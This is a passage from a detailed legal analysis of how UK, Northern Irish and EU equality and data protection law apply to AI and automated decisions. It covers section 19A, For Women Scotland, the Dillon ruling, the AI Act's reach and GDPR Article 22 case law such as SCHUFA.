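| Protection continues after maternity leave if the worse treatment results from the pregnancy (section 18) | *Brown v Rentokil* (1998) | Limited |

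### Postcodes and people outside the group

The claimant in *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian shopkeeper who complained about out-of-reach electricity meters, was not Roma, so her claim would have failed under the wording of section 19. Section 19A now allows a claim if a rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at "substantively the same disadvantage", and is not justified.

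Suppose a lender's model lowers the scores of applicants from certain postcodes, where 400 of 1,000 Asian applicants and 450 of 9,000 white applicants live. The postcode rule therefore affects 40% of Asian applicants and 5% of white ones, a strong sign of group disadvantage. Under section 19 only the 400 Asian applicants could sue. Under section 19A the 450 white applicants can sue as well, which brings the number of potential claimants to 850. Most of the people harmed are white, although postcode is a familiar proxy for race and developers usually think of the people it harms as members of the minority.

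David Mitchell, a barrister cited in the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* (2024), expects that it will be hard to predict how tribunals will read the phrase "substantively the same disadvantage". Machine-learning models make this harder, because the effect of one variable often depends on others. The same postcode might lower a high-income white applicant's score by ten points and a low-income Asian applicant's by fifty. The lender would argue that these are different disadvantages, and the white applicant would argue that both lost points because of where they live. The white applicant's claim would probably fail if the lender would have refused them anyway, for example over missed repayments.

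Section 19A is broader than *CHEZ*. The CJEU was interpreting the race directive, whereas the new section covers eight protected characteristics and applies to lending and public services as well as work. Lewis Silkin gives the example of a father with childcare responsibilities whose employer refuses him part-time hours. Full-time work disadvantages women as a group because they do more of the childcare, and the father can now argue that it disadvantages him in the same way. He could make the same argument about a recruitment model that scores applicants lower for career breaks.

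The government's claim that it was changing nothing had more support than employers' lawyers expected. In 2024 the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled, in a case brought by British Airways cabin crew over new work schedules, that tribunals could hear claims from people outside the disadvantaged group even under the old wording of section 19, by reading it in line with *CHEZ*.

Commentators often call section 19A "associative" discrimination, which Lewis Silkin thinks is a mistake. A rule requiring full-time work in the office may disadvantage someone who looks after a disabled parent, but the disadvantaged group is carers, and caring is not a protected characteristic. In the EU, by contrast, the CJEU held in September 2025 that the employment directive protects a parent who cares for a disabled child from indirect discrimination, and that the employer must make reasonable accommodation for the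 parent. The case concerned an Italian underground station worker who had asked for fixed shifts so that she could look after her severely disabled son.

British courts may take account of that ruling but need not follow it. Rota software that gives fewer shifts to people with fixed hours is therefore riskier for an employer in Milan than for one in Manchester. The difference in risk may be smaller than it looks. Women do more unpaid care than men, so a carer of either sex could try to bring a sex discrimination claim in Great Britain.

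### Job adverts, pay, disability and maternity

Section 60A comes from *NH*, in which an Italian lawyer said on the radio that he would not hire gay people. An employer now breaks the law by making a public statement about recruitment that would be direct discrimination if acted on, even if it has no vacancy and no victim has come forward. Generative AI makes it easier to do this by accident, for example if an employer publishes an advert drafted by a language model that asks for a "young man" for a warehouse job. A recruitment chatbot that tells one visitor the same thing is a harder case, because the statement must be "directed to the public or a section of the public". Section 60A does not apply to software that never shows an advert to women, because that involves no statement.

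Only the EHRC can enforce section 60A, so a British campaign group that finds a discriminatory advert can only report it to the EHRC, which may not act. In the Italian case, an association of lawyers sued, as Italian law allowed.

The equal pay change adds to section 79 the comparison across employers that Article 157 used to allow. If a city council pays several contractors to run its care homes and depots, and uses one program to set the wages of all their staff, a care worker could compare her pay with a depot driver's, provided their work is of equal value. If each contractor instead bought the same pay software from a vendor and could ignore its recommendations, the vendor would probably not count as the single body responsible for their terms, because it could not guarantee anyone equal pay.

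The new wording on disability affects who can ask for an adjustment to an automated test. The Equality Act defines disability by its effect on "normal day-to-day activities", which could be read to exclude rare events such as exams. In *HK Danmark* the CJEU asked instead whether an impairment, in interaction with various barriers, hinders someone's participation in professional life. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had already used that approach to count exams, job applications, night work and heavy lifting. An applicant with dyslexia who manages well at home but runs out of time in an online assessment therefore has a good argument that she is disabled.

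The regulations leave out the CJEU's reference to barriers, and the impairment must still have a substantial and long-term effect. The regulations also apply only to work, so if the same applicant struggles with a bank's automated identity check, the older and possibly narrower definition applies to her.

In *Brown v Rentokil*, the CJEU held that an employer may not count absence through illness caused by pregnancy towards a dismissal if it falls between the start of pregnancy and the end of maternity leave. A program that ranks staff by attendance over the previous two years could easily count that absence after a woman returns to work. Section 18 now makes clear that she can claim even though the ranking took place after her protected period ended. The employer should remove those days from the data. The regulations also protect women, such as partners in law firms, whose maternity leave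 comes from a contract or another scheme instead of the general statute, and they allow claims for discrimination at work because of breastfeeding.

### The complaint about scrutiny

Ministers published the draft regulations on 7 November 2023. A Commons committee debated them on 6 December, reportedly for less than an hour, and both Houses had approved them by 19 December. Neither House could amend the text. In the Discrimination Law Association's journal, Olivia Fletcher and Alice Ramsay of the law firm Leigh Day objected that the government never explained how it had chosen which EU rights to save. It held no consultation, carried out no full impact assessment and put no review clause in the regulations. They feared this would set a precedent for rewriting an Act of Parliament by regulation.

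The Cabinet Office replied that the regulations involved no policy change, so there was nothing to consult on. Time was also short, since the rights would have lapsed on 31 December. The EHRC welcomed the decision to preserve them but wanted enough opportunity to scrutinise the details.

The government's own Act had set the deadline, but the likely alternative in December 2023 was to lose the rights. The critics' strongest argument concerns section 19A. Officials had to turn a sentence in a judgment into a statutory test, and employers and claimants will now argue over the wording they chose. A consultation might have exposed the problem. The critics' worry about precedent was weaker, and Fletcher and Ramsay themselves thought a government was unlikely to use regulations to take equality rights away.

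That worry has since faded because most of the powers in the 2023 Act have expired, as the Scottish Government's *Assimilated law (Retained EU law)* confirms. Eccles and Chen point out that many reforms of EU-derived law have needed an Act of Parliament since 23 June 2026. In January 2026 the Department for Business and Trade reported that it had not needed to restate any further EU rights in the previous six months. The Welsh Government took this to reflect a view that domestic law already gave equivalent protection. If a court now finds that an EU equality right did lapse, ministers can no longer restore it under the power they used in 2023, and doing so may need an Act of Parliament.

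### For Women Scotland and the meaning of sex

The Supreme Court's ruling in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, on 16 April 2025, changed how organisations read the Equality Act more than the regulations had. The case began with a Scottish law intended to make women half of the non-executive members of public boards. Scottish ministers issued guidance that counted a trans woman as a woman if she had a gender recognition certificate, which legally recognises a change of gender. The campaign group For Women Scotland challenged the guidance and lost in the Scottish appeal court in 2023.

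The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, whether or not someone has a certificate. It also stressed that the Act still protects trans people, who can claim discrimination if they are treated worse because of gender reassignment or because of the sex someone believes them to be.

Supporters of the ruling, including several women's organisations, say it restores the meaning Parliament intended and makes single-sex services workable. The court accepted a similar argument, reasoning that including trans women with gender recognition certificates would undermine the purpose of addressing women's particular needs and disadvantages (quoted in the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings*, 2025).

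Opponents of the ruling, including trans organisations and Amnesty International, which intervened in the case, point to the Gender Recognition Act 2004, under which a certificate changes a person's gender "for all purposes". They argue that the ruling strips the certificate of much of its value and will lead to trans people being excluded from everyday services. Supporters reply that the 2004 Act allows for exceptions and that protection for gender reassignment remains. Sandhya Drew and Paul Crofts, two founders of the Discrimination Law Association, criticise the Equality Act itself for not explaining how to resolve conflicts between protected groups. They think it unsatisfactory to leave that to the courts case by case.

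Since the ruling, an AI audit in Great Britain that compares women with men under the Equality Act must group them by biological sex, while a test for gender reassignment discrimination compares trans people with everyone else. Few employers hold data that separates biological sex from trans status, because application forms often ask for gender and let applicants describe themselves.

The effect on the measured gap between men and women will usually be small. In the earlier example of a screening tool, 120 of 400 women and 300 of 600 men passed, a gap of 20 percentage points. If four of the 400 people recorded as women were trans women, the auditor would have to move them to the men's group. The gap would become about 19 points if all four had failed and 21 if all four had passed.

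Testing for gender reassignment is much harder, since an auditor can learn almost nothing from the pass rates of four people. The auditor would do better to submit the same application twice, changing only the details that suggest a person is trans, and compare the scores, and could also check whether identity software rejects people whose records carry two different first names. Section 19A also helps if a recruitment model marks applicants down for membership of women's clubs. A trans woman who belongs to one suffers the same disadvantage as the women in it, so she can claim without being a woman for the purposes of the Act.

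EU law and British law classify trans people differently. Under EU law, worse treatment because of gender reassignment has counted as sex discrimination since *P v S*, a British case that the CJEU decided in 1996. In March 2025 the CJEU also held that a trans man in Hungary could use the GDPR to have his gender corrected in an official register without proof of surgery. A company that audits the same model in Dublin and Leeds could therefore have to define the "sex" column differently in each city.

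### The race and disability bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised a draft Equality (Race and Disability) Bill. Its main measures would require employers with 250 or more staff to report their ethnicity and disability pay gaps, as they already do for men and women, and give ethnic minority and disabled workers an effective right to equal pay. At present, a Black worker who suspects that pay-setting software undervalues her has to prove race discrimination. An equal pay claim would be simpler, because once she identified a white colleague paid more for equal work, the employer would have to explain the difference.

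The bill has not appeared. In February 2026 the equalities minister, Seema Malhotra, reported good progress on the policy in an answer (Parallel Parliament, *Disability and Ethnic Groups*, 2026). On 25 March the government published its response to a consultation on pay gap reporting, but Brightmine's *Ethnicity and disability pay gap reporting* gives no start date for the new duty. The parliamentary session ended in April without the bill, and even the draft was still unpublished (Full Fact, 2026). The next King's Speech, in May, did not mention it. Plumbley-Jones (2026), in *The King's Speech*, suggested that progress might have to wait until 2027.

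Labour's 2024 manifesto had also promised stronger protection against dual discrimination, which is discrimination because of two characteristics combined. Section 14 of the Equality Act would allow some such claims, but no government has brought it into force. Without it, a Black woman has to claim race discrimination, sex discrimination or both separately, even if face recognition software fails more often for Black women than for Black men or white women.

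### New EU directives

The EU passed three equality directives in 2023 and 2024, all with deadlines in June 2026. The UK had no duty to adopt any of them, though Northern Ireland's position is more complicated.

The Pay Transparency Directive of May 2023, which member states must write into national law by 7 June 2026, matters most for software that sets pay. Employers must tell applicants the starting salary or range and may not ask about their past pay. A program that predicts the lowest salary a candidate will accept therefore loses one of its best inputs. Employees can also ask for the average pay, broken down by sex, of workers doing the same work as them or work of equal value.

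Under the EU Pay Transparency Directive, employers with at least 100 staff must eventually report their gender pay gaps. If a report shows a gap of 5% or more within any category of workers doing equal work, and the employer neither justifies it nor corrects it within six months, the employer must review its pay jointly with workers' representatives. Indirect discrimination law has no such threshold. The directive also compares pay within categories of work, much as conditional demographic parity does. EU legislators have therefore decided which workers to compare for pay, while judges still decide whom to compare in hiring case by case. In Great Britain, large employers report only company-wide gaps between men and women, so an employer can report no gap while underpaying women in every role if it employs enough of them in senior posts.

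The UK may now copy part of the directive voluntarily. The government has consulted on making employers state the pay in job adverts, or in writing before an interview where there is no advert. The Scottish organisation Close the Gap supported the proposal in its *Response to the UK Government consultation on equal pay and pay discrimination* (2026), arguing that relying on individual negotiation and previous salaries disadvantages women. Law360's *Burnham OKs Making Employers Put Pay In Job Ads* reports that Andy Burnham has since said, before the formal response to the consultation, that adverts will have to include pay.

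Two directives of May 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, the national organisations that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to give them independence, adequate resources, powers to investigate and a role in court proceedings. The preambles mention AI and call for equality bodies to have the staff and technology to assess whether automated systems comply with discrimination law. The EHRC already has most of these legal powers, and used them to support Manjang's case against Uber Eats. Its funding is less secure, because the Equality Act 2006 requires only what the minister considers reasonably sufficient. The Discrimination Law Association reported in 2025 that complex discrimination cases often wait up to three years for a full tribunal hearing, which makes support from a regulator important.

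The EU has not adopted its most ambitious proposal, a 2008 Commission draft directive to ban discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation outside work. It would have covered lending, housing and healthcare, but it needed the agreement of every member state and never got it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and members of the European Parliament and equality organisations protested. As of 2026, the EU's equality directives still do not ban discrimination on these grounds outside work.

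## 2020 to 2026: Northern Ireland's continuing link to EU equality law

Northern Ireland left the EU on different terms for equality law than the rest of the UK. In the withdrawal agreement, the UK promised that Brexit would not reduce certain rights there, and that Northern Ireland would update its law to match changes to six EU equality directives. Northern Ireland also has its own discrimination statutes. An employer that uses the same recruitment software in London and Belfast may therefore win a discrimination case in one city and lose a similar one in the other.

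### A separate set of statutes

Equality law is the responsibility of the Northern Ireland Assembly, which has never passed an equivalent of the Equality Act 2010. Claimants rely on older laws that mostly cover one characteristic each, such as the Sex Discrimination (Northern Ireland) Order 1976, the Race Relations (Northern Ireland) Order 1997 and the Disability Discrimination Act 1995, which the Equality Act replaced in Great Britain. Colin Murray, a law professor writing in the Discrimination Law Association's journal, attributes this to the Assembly's long suspensions and the difficulty of agreeing on equality under power-sharing. Geraldine McGahey, who heads the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland (ECNI), told a House of Lords committee that people in Northern Ireland have no protection from age discrimination outside employment, according to the Northern Ireland Scrutiny Committee's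 *Article 2 of the protocol/Windsor Framework* (2026).

Disabled people also have weaker protection in Northern Ireland. Suppose a recruitment model marks down anyone with an eighteen-month gap in their CV, and an applicant has one because she was being treated for cancer. In Great Britain she can claim under section 15 of the Equality Act, which covers unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a disability, and the employer must then justify the rule. In Northern Ireland a tribunal applying the 1995 Act would compare her with someone who is not disabled, and since a House of Lords ruling in 2008 that person must have the same gap. The model would mark both down, so this claim would fail. She would have to argue instead that the employer should have adjusted its process for her.

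Protection against religious and political discrimination is stronger. The Fair Employment and Treatment (Northern Ireland) Order 1998 covers religious belief and political opinion, at work and in services. Someone's school, first name or address can be a proxy for a Catholic or Protestant background. But employers with more than ten staff must record the community background of their workers and applicants, so they have the data to test a model for sectarian bias. Many employers in Great Britain have no such records.

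Public authorities must also consider equality under section 75 of the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, which predates the public sector equality duty and covers political opinion as well. In *Neill* (2006), the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal left enforcement of section 75 largely to ECNI. Someone who objects to a public body's system for scoring benefit claims therefore has a better chance of getting to court in England than in Northern Ireland.

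### What Article 2 promises

The Belfast (Good Friday) Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of conflict, has a chapter called "Rights, Safeguards and Equality of Opportunity". EU law supported many of the chapter's commitments, so the negotiators of the withdrawal agreement had to decide what would happen to them after Brexit. Article 2 of what is now the Windsor Framework requires the UK to ensure that leaving the EU causes "no diminution" of the rights in that chapter.

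The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission (NIHRC) explains the obligation in its *Submission the Northern Ireland Scrutiny Committee Inquiry on Article 2* (2026). For most of the EU law concerned, the standard is the one that applied on 31 December 2020. But Article 13 of the Framework requires Northern Ireland to follow the six directives in Annex 1 as the EU amends or replaces them. These are the race and employment directives of 2000, the sex equality directives of 2004 and 2006, a 1979 directive on social security and a 2010 directive on self-employed people. Courts must also interpret these directives in line with CJEU case law, including judgments given after 2020.

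Section 7A of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 gives these promises force in domestic law, and judges must disapply an Act of Parliament that conflicts with them. Parliament kept this requirement when it ended the priority of other EU law in 2023. If Parliament abolished indirect discrimination claims throughout the UK, an applicant in Belfast could ask a court to disapply the change, but an applicant in Leeds could not. NIHRC and ECNI can also go to court in their own names, before anyone has been harmed.

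The 2023 regulations that wrote CJEU rulings into the Equality Act do not extend to Northern Ireland. In most cases they did not need to, because the rulings still bind courts there. In the earlier example of a lender that marks down certain postcodes, a white applicant in Belfast could rely on *CHEZ*, as a white applicant in Leeds can rely on section 19A. But *CHEZ* applies only in the fields that the directives cover, which are fewer than those section 19A covers.

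Murray cites two CJEU rulings from 2021 that Northern Ireland courts have to follow. In a case against a Polish hospital, the CJEU held that treating some disabled workers worse than other disabled workers can be discrimination. Video interview software that accommodates deaf applicants but not those with speech impairments could break that rule, although the 1995 Act compares disabled people only with people who are not disabled. In *Braathens*, a Swedish airline offered to pay a passenger who complained of racial discrimination, but would not admit that it had discriminated. The CJEU held that he was entitled to have a court decide whether it had. A courier in Belfast with a complaint like Manjang's against Uber Eats could therefore insist on a ruling, even if the company offered the full sum he had claimed.

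A claim against a private company faces a further limit, because people can generally enforce an EU directive directly only against the state. Courts must interpret domestic law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. Interpretation can still sometimes include adding words. In 2009 an appeal tribunal in London added words to the 1995 Act, which then applied throughout the UK, to protect a mother who cared for a disabled son.

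### The Dillon case

The leading case on Article 2 concerns immunity from prosecution, not algorithms. The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 offered conditional immunity for crimes committed during the conflict. Martina Dillon, whose husband was shot dead in 1997, and other bereaved relatives argued that this took away rights under the EU's Victims' Directive, which lets victims challenge a decision not to prosecute. The High Court in Belfast disapplied the immunity provisions in February 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in September.

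The Labour government opposed immunity but still appealed the Article 2 ruling because it could restrict other laws. Another Belfast judge had already used Article 2 to disapply parts of the Illegal Migration Act 2023 in Northern Ireland. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Martina Dillon* describes the case as the first appeal against a decision to disapply an Act of Parliament under Article 2.

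On 7 May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the government. It asked whether Article 2, the 1998 chapter and the relevant EU law together met the test in the CJEU's 1987 *Demirel* judgment. Under that test, people can rely on a treaty provision only if it contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on further measures.

For the six Annex 1 directives, both sides accepted that individuals could have enforceable rights, and the court agreed. Other EU laws can also qualify if they are precise enough and fall within the ambit of the rights listed in the chapter or of its paragraphs on victims. The Victims' Directive did not help the families because the court found that it does not regulate a national policy of immunity after a conflict. Doughty Street Chambers, whose barristers acted on the families' side, reports in *Supreme Court clarifies approach to the Windsor Framework in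 Legacy Act challenge* that the court rejected the government's wider case on Article 2. The court also held that the EU Charter creates no free-standing rights under the Framework.

The judges did not say which people Article 2 protects. In the migration case the High Court had accepted that asylum seekers could rely on it, and NIHRC notes that the government did not dispute this. The disagreement since *Dillon* has been over which rights Article 2 covers. The judges said the rights listed in the chapter all concerned ending sectarian conflict. A week later Hilary Benn, the Northern Ireland Secretary, told MPs that Article 2 protects only rights of that kind, according to Parallel Parliament's *Supreme Court Dillon Judgment* (2026). NIHRC thinks this reads too much into an ambiguous passage. McGahey said ECNI could not yet give definitive advice.

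The government's reading is hard to reconcile with Annex 1. The directives there cover age and sexual orientation, which had little to do with the conflict, yet the court accepted that they can create enforceable rights and did not require a link to the conflict. A claim in Belfast over a biased recruitment model should therefore still be possible after *Dillon* if it rests on one of the six directives.

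The prospects for other EU law are worse. Murray (2026), in *Hollowing out Northern Ireland’s Post-Brexit Rights Protections in Re Dillon*, argues that the court wrongly applied a test for EU treaties to the 1998 Agreement, to which the EU was not a party, and set conditions that almost no other EU law can meet. Murray adds that the government's 2020 explanation of Article 2 called the Annex 1 directives "only a subset" of what the article protected. The Northern Ireland Office removed that document from its website the day after the judgment.

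After *Dillon*, people affected by AI may no longer be able to use one argument about data protection. NIHRC lists the protection of personal data among the human rights improvements that EU law brought to Northern Ireland. Before *Dillon*, someone in Belfast could have argued that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had unlawfully reduced protection from automated decisions. The claimant would now have to connect the GDPR to a right in the 1998 chapter, which does not mention personal data. The closest is the right to equal opportunity, which would help only if the decision was also discriminatory.

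The NIHRC wants the UK and the EU to settle the scope of Article 2 through the Joint Committee that oversees the withdrawal agreement. The committee's decision would automatically become part of UK law. If the two sides fail to agree, the dispute could go to arbitration, and the arbitrators could refer questions of EU law to the CJEU.

### The directives due in June 2026

ECNI and NIHRC say that Northern Ireland had to implement the EU's newest equality directives by the same deadlines as the member states. In evidence to a Commons committee (ECNI and NIHRC, 2025), they asked for the relevant provisions on pay transparency to be in Northern Ireland law by 7 June 2026 and those on equality bodies by 19 June.

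The commissions' case is strongest on equality bodies, because the two 2024 directives state in their titles that they amend four of the Annex 1 directives. The Pay Transparency Directive names no directive that it amends. According to *Keeping Pace*, by the campaign group Human Rights Consortium, the commissions argue that it still amends and replaces parts of the 2006 sex equality directive. The government could respond that the new directive only adds to the old one. The commissions could reply that both deal with equal pay for the same workers, and that the duty to keep pace would mean little if it depended on the title the EU chose.

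Ministers do not appear to have settled the question before the deadlines. In May 2026 NIHRC (2026) was still urging the government to explain how Northern Ireland law would follow the new directives.

Northern Ireland is the only part of the UK and Ireland where employers do not yet have to report their gender pay gaps. If the Pay Transparency Directive applies, larger employers there, including any that set wages by software, would have to report gaps for each category of worker. The equality bodies directives, if they apply, would require ECNI to have adequate resources. McGahey said ECNI's budget had fallen by some 58% over 10 to 15 years.

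### Whether the AI Act applies

The AI Act is not among the Annex 1 directives, so Northern Ireland has no duty to follow it under Article 2. It could still apply through Annex 2 of the Framework, which lists EU laws, mainly on goods, that continue to apply in Northern Ireland so that trade can cross the Irish border without checks. The Framework has separate procedures for changes to those laws and for new ones.

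If the EU amends or replaces a listed law, the change normally applies in Northern Ireland too. Under Article 13(3a), known as the Stormont Brake, 30 members of the Assembly can ask the UK government to block a change that would have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life. An entirely new EU law applies only if the UK and the EU agree in the Joint Committee, under Article 13(4). A UK minister can normally agree only after the Assembly has voted for the law. The minister can agree without a vote in exceptional circumstances, or if the law would not create a new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland.

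The AI Act falls under both procedures. In a memorandum to the Assembly, the UK government (2024) explained that the articles amending laws already in Annex 2 follow the first procedure, and everything else follows the second. The amending articles have little effect. Officials at the Department for Transport said that one of them, on ships' equipment, only requires those using existing powers to take the AI Act into account. The rules on bias follow the second procedure.

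According to Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, the European Commission has proposed adding the AI Act to Annex 2. The Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee's *Decision No 3/2025* (2025) added two other new EU laws on 29 April 2025. The next day a British minister told Parliament that the AI Act needed further discussion. In November a technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the EU's proposal as applying the Act "to a limited extent" and repeated that it needed the Joint Committee's agreement (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

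The AI Act still seemed to be outside Annex 2 in August 2026. Ciara Ferguson (2026), chair of the Assembly's scrutiny committee, told the UK government that the committee had opened an inquiry into Article 3 of the regulation amending the AI Act. Article 3 amends EU rules on machinery. If the AI Act had been in Annex 2, one would expect the committee to have examined the amendments to the Act as well.

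Adding the AI Act to the Windsor Framework might change less than the dispute suggests. The lawyer Barry Scannell called the proposal more symbolic than commercially necessary, because companies in Northern Ireland that sell AI products in the EU must comply with the Act anyway. A Belfast employer that uses a recruitment tool only for local jobs would be affected only if the "limited extent" included recruitment software.

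### The same tool in London and Belfast

The two cities' discrimination laws differ in both directions, so a company cannot simply comply with the stricter one.

| What the software does | London | Belfast |
|---|---|---|
| Gives fewer shifts to a mother who needs fixed hours to care for her disabled child | A tribunal may consider the CJEU's 2025 ruling on carers but need not follow it | A tribunal must follow the ruling as far as the wording of local law allows |
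| Rejects job applicants for a trait that nearly always goes with their religion | Direct discrimination only if everyone the rule disadvantages has that religion | *WABE* may allow a direct discrimination claim |
| Marks down a job applicant for having belonged to a political party | A claim only if membership reflects a protected belief | A claim for discrimination on political opinion |
| Gives older patients later hospital appointments | An age discrimination claim, which the hospital can defeat by justifying the rule | No age discrimination claim, though the hospital must consider age under section 75 |

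Courts in Northern Ireland have not settled how to define sex when they compare men and women in discrimination claims. *For Women Scotland* defined sex as biological sex in the Equality Act, but that Act does not govern these claims in Northern Ireland. Murray argues that courts there cannot simply adopt the definition, because EU law treats discrimination over gender reassignment as sex discrimination. A court might still adopt it if it found that Northern Ireland's separate statutory protection for gender reassignment gave trans people everything EU law requires.

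In June 2026 ECNI was seeking the High Court's permission to ask for a declaration on the point, while facing legal challenges from both sides. It had suggested that the government refer the question to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, but the Northern Ireland Secretary declined. Until a court decides, a company that audits a recruitment model in Belfast would be wise to calculate the gap between men and women under both definitions.

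## 2023 to 2026: two different rules on automated decisions

The UK GDPR applies throughout the UK, so a lender that uses software to make its decisions has the same data protection duties in Belfast as in London, but different duties in Dublin. Until February 2026, Article 22 restricted automated decisions in nearly the same words in the EU GDPR and the UK GDPR. The EU still forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK now allows most of them if the organisation offers safeguards. By the time Parliament changed the UK rule, the CJEU had begun to interpret Article 22 broadly, in judgments that do not bind UK courts.

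### Article 22 of the EU GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This includes decisions based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether she will repay a loan. Ending someone's welfare benefits has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions the right covers.

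Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 bars decisions based on special category data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation must have suitable safeguards in either case.

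The text did not specify whether organisations had to avoid these decisions by default or only had to stop when someone objected. It also did not specify how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer solely automated. European regulators, then including the ICO, answered both questions in their 2018 guidelines. They treated paragraph 1 as a ban, and they expected a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so an employee who routinely approves whatever the software recommends does not count. They also accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist, which allowed more automation than the wording of the ban suggests.

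The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European base, after the company removed them from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on Article 22.

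### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. A lender refused one person a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and would not disclose the data it used or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

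In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the CJEU had accepted that only the lender took the decision, Article 22 would have protected the applicant very little. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

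A credit agency in the EU must therefore itself qualify for an exception. It usually has no contract with the people it scores and has rarely asked for their explicit consent, so it depends on national law. The CJEU doubted whether the German provision on credit scoring was adequate, but left the German court to decide the question.

The reasoning could extend to other scores, such as those a company sells to employers or landlords. It fits best where the seller, like SCHUFA, decides for itself how to use people's data. A vendor that runs a recruitment tool on an employer's instructions is harder to call the decision-maker, although the employer remains responsible. The court also left open how strongly a recipient must rely on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a threshold clearly relies on it strongly enough, but a bank that follows the score in seven cases out of ten and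 looks at bank statements in the rest is harder to classify.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what explanation people can demand

In the case behind the second judgment, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, and the customer spent years trying to obtain that information.

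On 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a step-by-step description that the person cannot follow. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had worked 35 hours a week instead of 20.

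Companies cannot refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. The CJEU ruled out general rules like Austria's, which denied access where it would reveal a trade secret.

Such an explanation can help someone who suspects discrimination. If the applicant learns that she was refused the loan because she works part-time, she has identified a criterion that tends to disadvantage women, which is the starting point for an indirect discrimination claim. But she still does not know how women fared as a group, because the company only has to explain her own result.

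British judges, who can choose whether to follow these judgments, could adopt *Dun & Bradstreet* fairly easily, because the UK GDPR still includes a right to information about automated decisions. Adopting *SCHUFA* would be harder, because Parliament has replaced the article that the CJEU interpreted.

### The British rules since February 2026

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Someone whom software rejected in January 2026 can still rely on the old Article 22.

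Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation judging this must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one, as in the EU. A bank employee who approves 200 of a model's recommendations in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, which is hard to call meaningful involvement. If the employee reads the file, can ask for more documents and sometimes overrules the model, these rules would probably not apply to the decision.

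Article 22B still bans significant, solely automated decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data unless one of two conditions is met. Either the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision, or there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is necessary for a contract or has a legal basis. Because of the word "partly", a single item about an applicant's health brings the whole decision under this tighter rule, even if the model uses a hundred other variables.

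Article 22B also bars solely automated decisions that rely on the new "recognised legitimate interests", a legal basis organisations can use without the usual balancing exercise. If a company relied on this basis to score customers for fraud, a person would have to be meaningfully involved in any decision to close an account.

For all other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information on the decisions it has taken about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply even where a law authorises the decision, whereas under the EU GDPR the authorising law sets its own safeguards.

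The largest change is that a UK organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before it lets software decide. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) that the organisation may rely on any other lawful basis, including its ordinary legitimate interests. Suppose a letting agent uses software to reject prospective tenants without anyone reading their applications. In Dublin, the agent would have to show that this was necessary for a tenancy contract, which would be difficult with only ten applicants. In Leeds, the agent would have to weigh its interest in saving time against the applicants' interests, and offer the safeguards.

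Article 22D lets ministers define meaningful human involvement and significant effects. They can also add to the safeguards or rule out measures that fall short of them, but they cannot use that power to amend Article 22C. The European Commission relied on that limit when it renewed the UK's adequacy status. The limit protects less than it seems to, because Article 22C applies only to solely automated decisions. Ministers could declare that a quick glance at a score is not meaningful involvement, but if they declared that it was, decisions made that way would lose the safeguards without any change to Article 22C.

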